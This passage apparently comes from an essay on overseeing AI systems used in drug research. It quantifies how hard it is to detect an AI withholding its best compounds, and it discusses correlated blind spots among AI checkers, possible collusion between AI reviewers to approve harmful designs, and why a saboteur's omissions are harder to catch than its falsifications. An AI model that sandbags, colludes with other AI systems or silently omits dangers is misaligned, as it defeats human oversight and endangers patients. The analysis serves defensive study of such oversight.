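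Withholding is especially hard to detect in drug research because most candidates fail even when the AI is honest. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Suppose 10% of an honest AI's compounds would succeed, but only 5% would from an AI that holds back its best ideas. If 20 compounds from one AI all fail, that is weak evidence of withholding, since it would happen 12% of the time with the honest AI and 36% of the time with the withholding one. The checker would have to put about 180 compounds through trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest AI.

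Holding back would be much easier to detect on tasks that an honest AI nearly always completes. If an honest system solves 90% of a set of programming problems and one that holds back solves 45%, ten problems are usually enough to tell them apart. The honest system would solve six or fewer only 1% of the time, while the other would do so 90% of the time. But the checker has to know the honest rate, and nobody knows how many good compounds an AI system could have found.

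Matched tasks like OpenAI's avoid that problem by comparing the system with itself. They are cheap to run on a computer, but they can't detect a system that holds back equally on both versions. For C-17, the checker could ask an unrelated AI system or a team of chemists to look for a better compound, which would roughly double the cost of the search. If the second search finds one, the first system may have withheld it or just missed it. A better compound may still exist even if the second search finds none.

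### Checkers that fail together

Before the 1993 trial, researchers had tested fialuridine in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, and none of the tests predicted what would happen to patients. In a later study, rats tolerated about 2,000 times the highest human dose for ten weeks. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that human mitochondria have a protein that lets the drug in and that mouse mitochondria lack it. If the other species were like mice in this respect, testing all four provided little more evidence about human safety than testing one.

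Xu and colleagues then tested fialuridine in mice in which human cells had replaced most of the liver. These mice developed liver damage within 14 days at about ten times the human dose, while ordinary mice stayed healthy at 160 times that dose. Sofosbuvir, a related drug that is safe for the human liver, did not harm the mice with human liver cells, so the test doesn't reject every drug of this type. However, the researchers already knew what fialuridine did to people, and the test would not reveal damage to most other organs.

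AI checkers can share a blind spot if they were built on the same model or trained on similar data. Suppose four AI reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes were independent, all four would miss the same flaw only 0.16% of the time. But if 15% of flaws fall in a blind spot they share, all four miss about 15% of flaws, and adding a fifth reviewer of the same kind makes almost no difference. Adding a weaker reviewer that misses 40% of flaws, but whose mistakes are independent of the others', would reduce the figure to about 6%.

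Checkers could also fail together on purpose. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems might cooperate even if their goals differ, with the checker approving a harmful design in return for a share of the benefits. The main version of his argument requires systems that can verify each other's commitments, an ability he thinks is beyond human-level intelligence. Copies of one model that had the same goals wouldn't need to bargain.

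The defence is to use checkers that differ in their developers, data and methods, including some that measure the world directly. Using such a mix is more expensive, and people have to sort out the checkers' disagreements, many of which will be false alarms. It also offers no protection against a mistaken assumption shared by everyone involved, including the people who chose the checkers.

### Whether a saboteur has to predict the checks

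When the source has altered something, sabotage is harder than this makes it sound, because the source has to guess which checks its result will face. Five independent checks, each with a 30% chance of exposing a false result, will together expose it 83% of the time. Random spot checks are even harder to prepare for. Getting caught would also hurt the source, because it would give people a reason to re-examine everything else the source has supplied.

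The source would also have to predict biology. Experienced researchers with animal data and several earlier trials didn't foresee what fialuridine would do. An AI system that was no better at prediction couldn't count on a compound being harmful in a way that stayed hidden until after approval. The compound might be harmless or make the first volunteers ill. This protection will weaken as AI systems get better at predicting how drugs behave, the same ability that would make them useful for finding drugs.

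The objection is much weaker for omissions, because a source that notices a danger and doesn't mention it has no false record to protect. Keeping the choice of checks secret doesn't help much, because the typical size and length of drug trials are public knowledge. A trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, whichever patients the checker selects, and a one-year trial can't reveal a harm that takes two years to appear.
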